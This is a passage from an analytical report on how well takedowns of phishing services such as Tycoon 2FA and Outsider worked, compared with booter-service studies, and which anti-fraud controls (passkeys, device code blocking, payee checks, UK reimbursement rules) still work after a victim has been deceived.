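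The 9 million figure for Barracuda is calculated from ITPro's *Tycoon 2FA is down, but not out*, which reports that attacks fell by 77% but still exceeded two million a month. Microsoft's March figure is also calculated from the percentages it published.

CrowdStrike's finding of a full recovery covers only a short period in March and is based on small numbers. Its team handled at least 30 suspected incidents from 4 to 6 March. The break-ins also returned to an "early 2026" level that was already low. Microsoft's percentages imply about 6.2 million Tycoon 2FA emails in January, less than half of December's total.

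The service seems to have returned quickly by relying mainly on domains and internet addresses that the seizure had missed. CrowdStrike lists seven domains that the criminals had registered themselves and were using just after the seizure, the newest of which dated from 9 February. CrowdStrike also suggests that after the seizure the group acquired new internet addresses for signing in to victims' accounts, but only two of the ten it lists first appeared after 4 March.

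Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026) reports that attempts against the company's customers had already fallen by 92% from their July 2025 peak before anyone seized a domain. Attempts rose from about 30 a day in the month before the seizure to more than 50 a day in the rest of March, then dropped to 21 a day in April. Someone looking only at March might conclude that the operation had backfired.

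Part of the decline Microsoft reports came before the seizure. Microsoft says June's volume was 92% below the average for late 2025 and describes this as the decline since the operation began. But monthly volume fell by 13.9 million messages between late 2025 and June, and 6.2 million of that fall had happened by February, the last full month before the seizure. Measured from February, the decline was 87%.

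Some of that earlier fall may have come from another shutdown. In January, Microsoft took action against RedVDS, whose virtual computers many Tycoon 2FA customers used to send their emails. But Microsoft also mentions the usual lull after the holidays, and the decline among Okta's customers had started the previous August.

The monthly totals also make the response look slower than it was. Linked messages fell by only 15% in March and 22% in April, then by 74% in May. But almost a third of March's messages went out in a three-day burst early in the month. The rest of March averaged about 180,000 messages a day, compared with 318,000 in February, and April averaged nearly 200,000. So the daily rate probably fell by about 40% soon after the seizure, stayed near that level through April, and fell again in May.

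Customers may have left in May because their subscriptions ran out, or because the pages worked less well after the service began moving away from Cloudflare in late March. Cloudflare had made the pages harder to scan and take down.

Factors unrelated to the seizure may also have contributed. Phishing behind CAPTCHA pages fell by 65% in May, when Tycoon 2FA hosted less than a fifth of those sites. If each of its sites was used in about as many attacks as each rival site, the rivals' CAPTCHA phishing fell by about two-thirds, even though the March operation hadn't targeted them. A quiet month for phishing or a change in Microsoft's detection could have lowered both counts.

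That explanation doesn't work for July, when Microsoft found just 21,000 linked messages, 98% fewer than in June. CAPTCHA phishing recovered during the third quarter, while Tycoon 2FA almost vanished. Either the service had lost nearly all its customers, or it had changed so much that Microsoft no longer recognised it. KnowBe4's *The Tycoon 2FA Phishing Kit Has Evolved* (2026) gives some support to the second possibility. It cites the security firm eSentire's finding that Tycoon 2FA had resumed normal operations by May and now offered device code phishing.

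Microsoft helped lead the operation, so it was assessing its own work. The other companies sell protection against phishing and have an interest in reporting that the threat persists. Their published counts end in March or April, so they do not contradict the steep fall in Microsoft's counts from May onwards.

If February's volume had continued, about 44 million Tycoon 2FA messages would have gone out from March to July. Microsoft counted about 16 million. The difference of 28 million probably overstates the seizure's effect, since the service was already shrinking. It also doesn't account for what the same criminals sent through other services.

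### Where did the customers go?

Tycoon 2FA's customers could easily switch to another service because they owned much of what they needed. According to Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026), the control panel handled the phishing pages, hosting and victim tracking. Customers had their own sending tools and contact lists, and kept both after the seizure.

A campaign on 17 March sent more than 1.5 million messages to over 179,000 organisations, probably through a single sending tool or service. Most of the phishing pages ran on Tycoon 2FA, but others ran on EvilTokens and on Kratos, a service formerly called Sneaky 2FA. So whoever sent the emails could have replaced one phishing service with another without changing the rest of the campaign.

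Switching to another service also costs little. If an operator had just paid $355 for a month of service, RaccoonO365's price, and had to pay the same again elsewhere, the second payment would reduce the $2,000 profit in the invented campaign from the profit equation by about 18%. Any losses while the pages were down would be additional.

Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2026) describes a rapid move from Tycoon 2FA to rivals, including Mamba 2FA and EvilProxy. According to Barracuda totals reported in SecurityWeek's *Tycoon 2FA Loses Phishing Kit Crown Amid Surge in Attacks*, attacks using Tycoon 2FA and three rivals rose from roughly 20 million to more than 23 million after the seizure. SecurityWeek doesn't give the period, but if these are monthly figures, Tycoon 2FA lost about 7 million attacks and the three rivals gained about 10 million.

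The rivals therefore gained more than Tycoon 2FA lost. Some of their growth must have had another cause, such as new customers or larger campaigns by existing customers. Microsoft's data show a similar pattern in March, when CAPTCHA phishing more than doubled even though Tycoon 2FA's share of the sites involved had dropped from about three-quarters at the end of 2025 to 41%.

Barracuda published its account in mid-April, before the general fall in CAPTCHA phishing in May. By the end of June, Microsoft saw no single service operating near Tycoon 2FA's former scale. Both findings can be right, because several smaller services may have taken Tycoon 2FA's customers at first and then declined later in the spring.

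New services kept appearing. The Hacker News' *Mirage2FA Surge Hits 4,500 US and EU Companies* (2026) describes one that may have stolen more than 9,000 session tokens. *BigBear 2 PhaaS Campaign Steals 5000+ Microsoft Credentials* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that another, BigBear 2.0, took more than 5,000 Microsoft logins. Neither report shows that these services' customers came from Tycoon 2FA, but criminals looking for a replacement had other services to choose from.

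The evidence for a move to device codes is more direct. Barracuda found a device code campaign that reused distinctive parts of Tycoon 2FA's code and, like the original, was filled with motivational comments. Okta noticed similar methods of avoiding security scanners, and Proofpoint found a device code lure that still contained part of a Tycoon 2FA link. Evidently, some people who were connected with the old service or had copied its code were using the new method.

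The seizure may have sped up a move to device code phishing that many operators would have made anyway, so it didn't necessarily cause the method's wider growth. EvilTokens launched in February, before the seizure, and the method appeals to operators because it works even against someone with a security key.

There is less reason to connect the seizure with the nearly tenfold rise in malicious calls through Microsoft Teams. Weekly attempts rose by only about 80% in the first half of 2026, so they must have grown more than fivefold before January. Calls increased by 31% in May and another 27% in June, so a few former Tycoon 2FA customers may have started making them. But calling victims requires different skills and more labour, and no source links any of the callers to the service.

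### Did Outsider survive?

Outsider was a Chinese-language service for stealing payment card details through text messages. Google sued the group behind it on 12 June 2026, and the FBI announced an operation with Google and the network company Lumen the next day. The FBI said it had seized the main administration servers, an online shop, thousands of domains and money from payment wallets, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

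The security firm Group-IB found more than 700 new phishing pages within a month of the lawsuit, about 96% below the earlier monthly average. It had identified more than 100,000 pages between December 2025 and May 2026, or almost 17,000 a month. Infosecurity Magazine's headline was that the kit "survives", with no mention of how far the number had fallen.

The comparison is somewhat uncertain because Group-IB uses the figure 700 for both pages and domains, and one domain can hold many pages.

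| Unit | Before, per month | After, per month | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 16,700 | 700 | 96% |
| Domains, if the 700 appeared in one month | 1,700 | 700 | 58% |
| Domains, if they appeared from mid-June to early September | 1,700 | 260 | 84% |

The domain rows are also based on the assumption that Group-IB collected its earlier total of 10,000 domains over the same six months as the pages, which Group-IB doesn't state.

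Group-IB recognises Outsider's pages partly by a file name that no other kit uses. If the developer or a customer renamed that file after the operation, later pages would have been left out of the count. Researchers may also have searched harder once the case was in the news, which could have raised the count.

The kit survived in the sense that some customers could still create pages. Group-IB received one of their texts, which impersonated Singapore's transport authority, three weeks after the FBI's announcement. But the business around the kit suffered badly. The developer deleted the Telegram channel that had advertised it, and the FBI had the servers that ran the service. The number of cards the new pages stole would be a better test of survival, since a page does no harm if no victim reaches it.

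The customers had a strong motive to continue. James (2026), in *FBI dismantles Chinese phishing service that coached buyers to generate scam sites*, reports that the FBI connected the $88 product with 3.87 million stolen cards and $1.9 billion in losses. Group-IB counted about 230 active buyers, which would put losses at more than $8 million per buyer. The service may have had many more buyers over its life, and losses are not the same as the criminals' income. Still, the fee is so small compared with the possible takings that losing the service would inconvenience a successful operator but give them no reason to quit.

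### When police also make arrests

The shutdowns of RaccoonO365 and LabHost, an earlier phishing service, involved arrests as well as the loss of domains. Microsoft seized 338 RaccoonO365 websites in September 2025, and police later arrested its developer. Its customers could still switch to other services. CrowdStrike describes Tycoon 2FA as RaccoonO365's main competitor, and Microsoft says criminals often moved to alternatives like Tycoon 2FA after earlier shutdowns.

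The timing partly supports this. Tycoon 2FA's share of QR code phishing campaigns peaked in November 2025 and its share of CAPTCHA phishing sites in December, two to three months after the RaccoonO365 seizure. But Okta saw Tycoon 2FA decline throughout the autumn. Okta's customers may have been poor targets for the newcomers to Tycoon 2FA, or Tycoon 2FA's higher shares may reflect a fall in other phishing rather than an influx of customers.

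London's Metropolitan Police and its partners closed LabHost in April 2024. The service had about 2,000 paying users, who had created more than 40,000 fraudulent sites. Police arrested 37 people in four days, and a man who helped create and run the service later received eight and a half years in prison.

The police also sent messages to 800 LabHost users, showing them how much they had paid and how much stolen data they had received. Users who change services after a domain seizure lose a subscription, but those who received these messages also learned that LabHost had kept records and that the police had them. This gives them a reason to hesitate before joining another service, which might keep records too.

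That reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't show how many LabHost users stopped. The arrests, seizure and warnings all came within a few days, so their effects are hard to separate. The RaccoonO365 case is slightly more useful because the seizure came months before the arrest, but the service's customers had probably dispersed by then.

### Evidence from attacks for hire

The most careful research on shutdowns concerns booters, websites that flood other people's internet connections with traffic for a fee. Like phishing services, booters sell cheap subscriptions to customers who couldn't build the tools themselves. Researchers can count booter attacks with networks of decoy computers, so they don't have to rely on data from one security company's customers.

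*Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) used five years of attack records to estimate how many attacks would have occurred without each intervention, given the trend and the season. Closing a single booter reduced attacks significantly but briefly. Broader interventions had longer effects. When the forum HackForums closed its market for booters, attacks fell for 13 weeks. An FBI operation in December 2018, which combined seizures of many sites with arrests, cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. Highly publicised court cases had no consistent effect.

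The study also compares Britain with the United States. Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning young people who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. During that campaign, attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American targets continued to rise. Other differences between the countries could have contributed, but the comparison is stronger evidence than a before-and-after count.

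*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) studied two later waves of seizures, which began in December 2022. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and every site seized in the second came back, typically within two days. The returning sites closely resembled the old ones but had 80% to 90% fewer visitors. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40% for at most six weeks, and the second had little effect.

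These results show that a service can return almost at once and still lose most of its business, so CrowdStrike's report of Tycoon 2FA's quick recovery doesn't contradict Microsoft's report of its long decline. The booter studies also give a reason to doubt that one service's decline reduces total phishing for long, since customers found other booters within weeks.

Phishing might recover from a shutdown even faster than booter services do. Many booter customers are young people who want to win a game or annoy somebody, and a seizure notice may be enough to deter them. A phishing operator who makes a living from stolen accounts has more reason to persist. But the operator may also find it harder to start again. A booter customer needs only a new website and a small payment, while an operator in the middle of a campaign may lose the pages that thousands of emails already link to.

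### How to measure a shutdown

A useful measurement starts long before the shutdown. A chart that began in February would miss Okta's 92% decline before March and make the 66% rise in Okta's raw count look like a result of the seizure. Daily counts also help, because one burst at the start of March hid much of the change in Microsoft's monthly total.

It also needs to cover the rivals. The simplest calculation is

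net reduction = attacks lost by the target − attacks gained by its rivals because of the shutdown

By Barracuda's figures, the shutdown removed about 7 million attacks a month from the service and may have added up to 10 million at its rivals. If it caused at least 7 million of the rivals' extra attacks, there was no net reduction. If it caused only 3 million, the net reduction was 4 million a month. Attack totals don't show how many of those extra attacks the rivals would have gained anyway. To estimate that, researchers would have to follow particular customers from the old service to the new one, for example by their sending tools, link patterns or payment wallets.

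The choice of what to count matters just as much. Microsoft observed that after the seizure, people who clicked were much less likely to reach a working Tycoon 2FA page, a benefit that a count of emails would not show. CrowdStrike counted break-ins, which are closer to the harm, and saw no material decline, but with only about ten incidents a day among its customers, it could easily have missed a modest improvement. Pooling break-in data from several companies would give a more reliable answer.

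Barracuda points out that stolen session tokens can stay valid after a phishing service is seized, so thieves may keep access to accounts they have already entered. An early drop in new phishing emails therefore won't produce an equally early drop in fraud losses.

### Domains, hosting, people and trust

Seizing domains is quick and breaks the links in emails already sent, but domains are also the easiest part to replace, and Tycoon 2FA had spares ready. Seizures do the most damage when they include the control panels, because customers then lose access to their campaigns and stolen data. Copies of the code stay in circulation after a seizure, however, and Tycoon 2FA itself is widely believed to derive from an older kit called Dadsec (Cloudflare, 2026).

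Lost hosting took longer to replace. Before the seizure, most of the Tycoon 2FA activity that Okta detected came from three network companies. Within two days it had spread to new ones, and only one of the original three still carried it. Replacing Cloudflare was harder because the service needed a host that would hide its pages from scanners as well as keep them online. Microsoft saw it try various alternatives. By the second quarter, more than 40% of its new domains used Russia's .ru ending, which presumably made them easier for filters to flag as suspicious.

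RedVDS was disrupted more, and Microsoft says the service has lost over 95% of its infrastructure since January. That infrastructure was its product, whereas a phishing service can move its software to another company's computers.

Arrests can remove the people who know how a service works, but only where police can reach them. Tycoon 2FA's main developer is apparently still free. Even after an arrest, others may be able to keep the service running, because services divide the work. Tycoon 2FA had separate partners for marketing, payments and technical support.

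Damage to reputation is the hardest effect to measure. When Microsoft's investigators tried to buy access to Tycoon 2FA before the seizure, the seller refused to deal with them without a trusted intermediary. Microsoft says other services also tightened access, moved into private channels or closed as the pressure increased. This caution protects a service but also turns away customers, because the seller can't tell a genuine new buyer with $300 from an investigator. Herley and Florêncio's argument about distrust between criminals applies here too, since a customer who has lost one prepaid subscription has reason to want a cheaper or shorter one next time.

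Judging by the booter studies, these methods usually work better when several are combined. A seizure makes customers look for another service at the same time as arrests and warnings make them wonder which ones are safe. Closing several services at once also leaves them fewer alternatives. The operation against EvilTokens in September 2026 combined arrests with seizures, but it is too recent to show whether the combination worked better.

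### Can AI rebuild a service?

AI can help with the pages and the code, but criminals could already replace those quickly. CrowdStrike saw Tycoon 2FA continue to produce AI-generated decoy pages at its usual pace after the seizure. This probably helped the service, but a shortage of decoy pages hadn't been what limited it.

Outsider offers a better test. Google alleges that its software used Google's Gemini model and other AI tools to help customers build scam websites quickly, according to Law360's *Google Sues Phishing Ring Over Using AI To Build Scam Sites*. James reports that the service also coached buyers in making sites with AI. Yet the number of new pages seems to have fallen by more than nine-tenths after the disruption. If pages were what a disrupted service lacked, these customers should have recovered unusually fast.

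That fall more likely came from losing servers, domains and a sales channel than from losing access to the AI, though the latter may have contributed. Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing* reports that a federal judge barred the group's members from using Gemini and other AI tools for text-message scams. But the members are unidentified people in China, who can ignore an American court order and use a downloaded model that no company controls.

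AI may help new phishing services more than it helps a damaged one recover. EvilTokens was largely "vibe coded" and attracted about 1,000 users within months. If one developer with AI can now build a service that used to take a team, more replacements will appear, and shutting down any single service will achieve less. But copying old code has a similar effect. Tycoon 2FA's rivals were adopting its tools within six weeks of the seizure.

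A new service still has to find hosts that tolerate it, a way to receive payments, and customers who trust it to deliver. Software can register domains or answer customers' questions, but it can't give a new seller a track record, release a developer from prison, or recover a seized wallet. Most of the returning booters' visitors stayed away, even though the websites were working again within days.

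## Which controls still work after a victim has been deceived?

By the time a victim types in a password or agrees to a payment, filters, site removal and shutdowns have failed to stop the fraud. But the criminal still has to get into an account or get money out of one, and a sign-in service or bank can block that step. Such a block is most useful if it works even when the victim believes everything the criminal says. It can do this by relying on facts that AI can't change however convincing it makes the story, such as which website a browser is connected to or who owns a bank account.

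### How a passkey defeats relay phishing

When someone creates a passkey, their phone, computer or hardware key generates a pair of linked cryptographic keys for that one website. The device keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. Each later sign-in has four steps:

1. The site sends a challenge, which is a random number it has not used before.
2. The browser checks which web address it is connected to and looks for a passkey created for that address.
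3. Once the owner confirms with a fingerprint, a PIN or a touch, the device uses the private key to sign the challenge together with the address.
4. The site uses the public key to check the signature, and checks that the signed address is its own.

Suppose a relay at a lookalike address forwards a real bank's passkey challenge to a victim. The victim's browser has no passkey for the lookalike address, so it has nothing to send. This stops the sign-in however good the lure was, even if the address differs from the bank's by a single letter that the victim overlooks. If the relay did obtain a signature made for its own address, the bank would reject it. The victim also can't read out a code to the criminal, because there is no code.

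Passkey protection fails if the site also accepts something weaker. A relay can leave out the passkey option and show a password box instead, so an account that still accepts a password and a texted code is as exposed as before. A criminal can also attack the recovery process by claiming to have lost the device. Closing these routes makes it harder for honest customers who have lost their only device to get back in.

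### How many accounts do passkeys protect?

The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, estimates that 5 billion are in use. In its survey of 11,000 people in ten countries, 75% had enabled a passkey on at least one account, and 49% regularly used passkeys when they were available. Among organisations with at least 500 employees, 68% had introduced or were introducing passkeys for staff. The researchers interviewed people online, so the results probably overstate adoption in the general population.

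Records of actual sign-ins give lower figures. In October 2025 the FIDO Alliance published data from large companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and PayPal. On average, 93% of their accounts could have a passkey, 36% had one, and 26% of sign-ins used one. The password manager company Dashlane (2026) found that passkeys made up fewer than three in ten logins even at Google, the leader in its ranking. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports, however, that passkey sign-ins in Dashlane's data have doubled.

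Lack of familiarity doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to using passkeys. In a survey of security professionals, 87% knew about passkeys but 43% still signed in to work with a password (Pogorelec, 2026, *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*). Large public services may do more to change habits. In September 2026, Britain began offering passkeys to the more than 23 million users of its government sign-in service (Jadhav, 2026, *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*).

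Partial adoption of passkeys could still reduce phishers' profits considerably. Suppose the invented campaign from the profit equation went after logins, and 36% of its would-be victims had accounts that accepted only a passkey. Takings would fall from $5,000 to $3,200, labour costs from $1,000 to $640, and profit from $2,000 to $560. The real effect today must be smaller, because many accounts with a passkey still accept a password, and people who adopt passkeys early are probably harder to deceive.

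None of these figures shows how many account takeovers passkeys have prevented. Microsoft reports that its security software contains more than 81,000 compromised accounts a month and disrupts more than 45,000 relay phishing attacks. But criminals had already entered the compromised accounts, so the first figure reflects damage limited after a break-in. Microsoft doesn't say how many break-ins the software missed.

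### What stops device code phishing?

Passkeys don't stop device code phishing, because the victim signs in on the real site. Huntress nevertheless recommends them after dealing with EvilTokens, saying they leave no replayable token for a criminal to steal. That is misleading for this kind of attack, because a passkey replaces the password but the site still issues a token after sign-in. By Huntress's own account, victims of the campaign completed their multi-factor authentication correctly. The attacks hit 344 organisations in five countries, mostly during 16 days in March 2026.

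Blocking device code sign-ins works better. An organisation that uses Microsoft's services can refuse them except in approved cases, such as for a meeting-room screen. If a victim then enters an attacker's code, the attacker gets no access. Blocking inconveniences staff whose equipment or software has no other convenient way to sign in, so an organisation needs to find out who uses the method before turning it off. A video service whose customers sign in on televisions could hardly abandon it altogether.

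During the attack, Huntress noticed that the criminals were signing in from Railway, a legitimate company that rents out computing power, and blocked Railway's addresses for more than 60,000 organisations. This was fast, but the criminals could rent computers elsewhere, whereas blocking device codes doesn't require knowing where the next attack will come from.

### Can a stolen session be made useless?

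Session tokens are valuable to thieves because they normally work on any computer. Google's Chrome browser now offers websites a feature that limits this, Device Bound Session Credentials. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, explain that the browser creates a key inside a security chip at sign-in, and nobody can copy that key off the machine. The site issues short-lived session tokens, and to get a new one, the browser must prove that it still has the key. A thief who copies a token to another computer therefore soon loses access.

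Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in session theft but give no figure. Chrome began offering the feature on Windows in April 2026, and in May Google announced in *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) that it was on by default for users of its workplace software. Honest users should hardly notice the feature, since it runs in the background of the browser.

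The feature is mainly meant to stop malware that copies tokens from a victim's computer. It probably does much less against relay phishing, where the attacker's system takes part in the sign-in and could register its own key. The real site would then tie the session to the attacker's machine. Google is working on tying sessions to a key that the site trusted before the sign-in began, which would close this gap. Device code phishing poses the same problem, because the site issues the token to the attacker's device from the start.

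Tying a session token to one computer could reduce an attacker's income even if that computer is the attacker's own. Criminals often sell access instead of using it, and a buyer can't use a token that works only on the seller's computer. The seller would have to sell remote control of that computer or do the rest of the fraud personally.

As a last resort, the organisation can end the session. This requires changing the password, cancelling the tokens that let the attacker renew access, and removing any device the attacker has registered. The only inconvenience for an honest user is having to sign in again.

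A fast response matters more now that attackers can use AI to search a stolen inbox within minutes. In one device code attack, Microsoft's software detected the unusual sign-in and the activity that followed, and cut the attacker off within four minutes, before any payroll fraud occurred. Microsoft chose this example and says response times vary, so it shows that such a fast response is possible, but not that it is typical.

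### Why banks were the weak point for spammers

Research on an older trade, selling goods through spam, suggests that payment may be a better place to intervene than websites. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links over three months of 2010 from spam advertising medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They used software to trace who had registered the domains and hosted the sites, and made more than 100 purchases to see which banks received the money. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam.

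| What sellers needed | Share of the largest supplier | How hard it was to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | almost 40% | often under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | just over 10% | from about $30 a month, available on demand |
| A bank to accept card payments | over 60% | days or weeks, plus fees and checks |

Domain registrations were also concentrated, but sellers could move to another registrar cheaply. Changing banks was harder because few banks would knowingly accept such risky customers. Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for another four months. Many sellers changed banks in that time, but only one bank was new to the researchers' list.

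*Priceless*, a follow-up by McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), tested what happened when companies complained about the sellers' payment accounts. It looked at the next purchase from each seller after one of its accounts fell out of use. When the account had drawn a complaint, 69% of these purchases went through a different bank and 21% failed, compared with 45% and 18% when nobody had complained.

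So complaints made sellers change banks much more often, but the failure rate was barely higher. Changing banks could still be expensive, because banks held back part of these sellers' income as security, and a seller who lost an account could forfeit more than $1 million. Complaints worked best against sellers of pirated software, where one manufacturer pursued every new account they opened. By late 2011, people in that trade were writing on forums that all the sales programmes had closed.

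Sellers of medicines tried to protect their income by screening customers for investigators, but the screening cost them much of that income. After one programme demanded photo identification, a member complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through.

Complaints to banks can fail to stop sellers even when only a few banks handle the payments. WUSF (2016) reports that McCoy later traced 97% of cases in a study of counterfeit luxury goods to three major Chinese banks. The banks closed accounts after complaints, but the sellers soon returned, often at the same bank. Visa could fine a bank up to $200,000 for repeat offences, but it also wanted the banks' legitimate business. The banks spammers used in 2010 were mostly small and had less bargaining power.

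### Does phishing have a similar weak point?

Spammers needed card payments because their customers were buying something, but phishers have more ways to collect money. The toll-text gangs most resemble spammers when they charge stolen cards through sham online shops, since each shop needs a payment account. When they sell phones loaded with stolen cards, the buyer can spend at ordinary shops, whose banks have done nothing wrong.

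Bank transfers go to recruited accounts, which many people can supply at many banks, but these accounts are also unevenly spread. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by Britain's payments regulator, covers "authorised push payment" scams, in which the victim is tricked into making a transfer. It found that before new rules took effect, the firms with the highest rates received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total payments, as those with the lowest. That is a weaker concentration than three banks handling 95%, but it shows where stricter checks would do the most good.

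Cryptocurrency removes the bank from part of the route the money takes. Cutting off a payment method works well if customers won't switch to another. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied the leaked records of a service that sold attacks on websites. After it lost access to PayPal and turned to Bitcoin, customers who had used conventional payments were unlikely to switch. Cutting off conventional payments can't hurt phishing services whose customers already pay in cryptocurrency, as RaccoonO365's did. Investment fraudsters have also learned to guide victims through buying cryptocurrency.

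Escrow markets on Telegram are the nearest equivalent to the spammers' banks. They let a fraudster and a launderer who don't trust each other do business by holding the payment until the launderer delivers. This removes much of the risk of cheating that Herley and Florêncio described. The largest was Huione Guarantee, part of the Cambodian group Huione. The tracing company Elliptic estimated the market's total transactions at about $27 billion.

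In May 2025 the US Treasury proposed cutting Huione Group off from the American financial system. The same month, Telegram removed the channels of the group's market, which announced that it was closing. Elliptic then saw merchants move to rivals, especially Tudou Guarantee, in which Huione owned a 30% stake. The largest market closed but the trade continued, much as it does after a phishing service is seized. The action does little harm to honest customers, except those who used the group's ordinary payment business. A lasting effect would probably require action against each replacement as it appeared.

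### Checks before the money moves

A bank can block the toll gangs' usual method by making customers log in to its app before they add a card to a phone wallet, as some banks already do. A prompt that only asks the victim to approve a new wallet is weaker, because the gang can use the fake page to tell the victim to expect it.

In the invented campaign, the operator turns 25% of thefts into money and breaks even at 15%. A wallet check that stopped two in five cash-outs would lower the rate to 15% and remove the profit. This assumes the operator can't use the card in another way, such as to buy things online. The check inconveniences customers who don't use the app, because they need to call the bank or visit a branch. Delaying the first use of a newly added card by a day would achieve little by itself, since these gangs already wait seven to ten days.

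A payee-name check compares the name a customer enters for a bank transfer with the name on the receiving account. British banks call this Confirmation of Payee, and banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. It is suited to catching invoice fraud, in which the payer thinks the money is going to a known company. In the H2-Pharma theft, such a check could have flagged that the American account didn't belong to the German supplier, unless the criminals had opened it in a similar name.

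A bank's warning that the payee's name doesn't match the account works only if the payer believes the bank over the criminal. Fraudsters can explain a mismatch in advance, or avoid one by giving the real name of the recruited account holder. Nicknames and trading names also cause false alarms, so people learn to ignore warnings. If banks refused large payments when the names didn't match, the check would no longer depend on the payer's judgement, but it would also stop some genuine payments.

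A delay gives the bank or the victim time to discover the fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. This could help a company that phones its supplier the next day. It helps much less in investment fraud, where victims may take 18 months on average to report the loss, according to claims data cited by Frontier Economics.

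Holding every payment would be hard to justify. After Britain's new rules took effect, scams made up about £116 of every £1 million sent through the country's main instant payment system. A bank that held every payment would therefore delay about £8,600 for each £1 of fraud. If it could pick out 1% of payments by value that contained half the fraud, it would delay about £170 for each £1 of fraud it held. The delay to honest customers depends mainly on how well the bank chooses which payments to hold.

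### What happened when Britain made banks pay?

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of these scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. This was a bigger change for receiving firms, which held the criminals' accounts and had generally paid nothing before. The rules cover individuals, very small businesses and charities, so a company the size of H2-Pharma would have no claim.

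Frontier Economics compared the first year under the rules with 2023. The value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, and the number of scam payments fell from roughly 39,600 to 34,700 a month. The number rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of lower-value scams. Firms said they had added monitoring, warnings, payment holds and checks on incoming money, and that the prospect of paying victims had led many of them to add these controls.

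The rules applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Britain also extended name checks to many smaller firms and allowed longer payment holds in the same month, so the effects are hard to separate. The differences between firms are better evidence. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming scam money cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by no more than 23%. Some of this would happen by chance, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more normal one. But the large falls at all five of the worst firms suggest that liability had an effect.

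The estimate leaves out any scam that took more than six months to report. It is therefore weak evidence about long investment frauds, which are among the frauds where AI could save criminals the most labour.

Payment firms reimbursed 65% of all losses to these scams, up from 54% before. For claims within the rules, the figure was 88%, or £316 million in 18 months, according to the payments regulator (PSR, 2026). Despite fears of carelessness and invented claims, the regulator has seen no sign that people are significantly less cautious, and firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value as false. However, just 24% of consumers knew about the policy in early 2025, so carelessness could still increase as more people learn of it.

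Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Honest customers faced more checks, mainly on riskier payments such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges or abroad, but they still made more instant payments overall than before.

The benefit could disappear if the fraud merely moved to payments the rules don't cover, such as international transfers. Losses to international transfer scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rules caused that whole increase, it would cancel more than half of the £73 million. After also adding £18 million for scams not yet reported, Frontier Economics puts the net result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. It thinks the net result is probably positive because fraud would have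 grown without the rules, but it couldn't measure that growth.

### Does awareness training help?

Of these controls, training depends most on potential victims, since it works only if they recognise the fake. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns and gave various kinds of training to some of the people who clicked. Trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of untrained employees.

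The choice of lure mattered far more than the training. About 2% of recipients clicked on a link to update a password, compared with 31% for a supposed change to the holiday policy. A criminal who finds a better topic, with or without AI, can therefore raise the click rate by many times more than the training lowers it. Employees who completed an interactive exercise did better later, but most people spent little time on the material, and those who finished may have been more careful to begin with.

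An earlier trial had a similar result. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. Training shown after a click did not make people more resistant, and it seemed to make some more likely to click again. But employees were good at reporting suspicious emails, and their reports helped detect new campaigns quickly.

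Reporting can work even if only a few people recognise a phishing email. If 1,000 employees receive the same email and 1% report it, the security team gets ten warnings and can remove the other copies. AI could weaken this defence by making each email different. A lure written for one person may never reach a colleague who would have recognised it.

### Which controls depend least on the victim?

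The table ranks controls by how well each should hold up against better lures, not by how much fraud it prevents. It starts with the controls that don't depend on the victim and ends with those that depend on the victim most.

| Control | What the victim has to notice | How criminals can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey with no weaker alternative | nothing | device codes, stolen tokens, account recovery |
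| Blocking device code sign-ins | nothing | another kind of phishing |
| Adding cards only through the bank's app | nothing | online purchases, access to the app |
| Reimbursement that makes receiving banks liable | nothing, for the checks on incoming money | foreign accounts, cryptocurrency |
| Action against escrow markets | nothing | a rival market |
| Ending stolen sessions | nothing, if software detects the theft | acting within minutes |
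| Payment delay | the fraud, before the hold ends, unless the bank spots it | coaching the victim |
| Payee-name check | that the names differ, and that this matters | an explanation prepared in advance |
| Awareness training | the fake itself | a more suitable lure |

Action against escrow markets can still work well after a victim has been deceived, but the trade soon moved to rival markets. A payee-name check is much less effective at that stage, though it may stop many honest mistakes and simple invoice frauds at little cost. Reimbursement works partly by getting banks to use the other payment controls, so its effect depends on which ones they choose.

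### What if the victim pays willingly?

Payments that the customer did not authorise accounted for £703 million of about £1.3 billion in reported British fraud losses in 2025, so controls on accounts and cards still address more than half of the problem. The main objection to stronger sign-in controls is that criminals will instead persuade account owners to send the money themselves. A passkey can't prevent that, because the right person is signing in, but the shift to this kind of fraud is far from complete in Britain.

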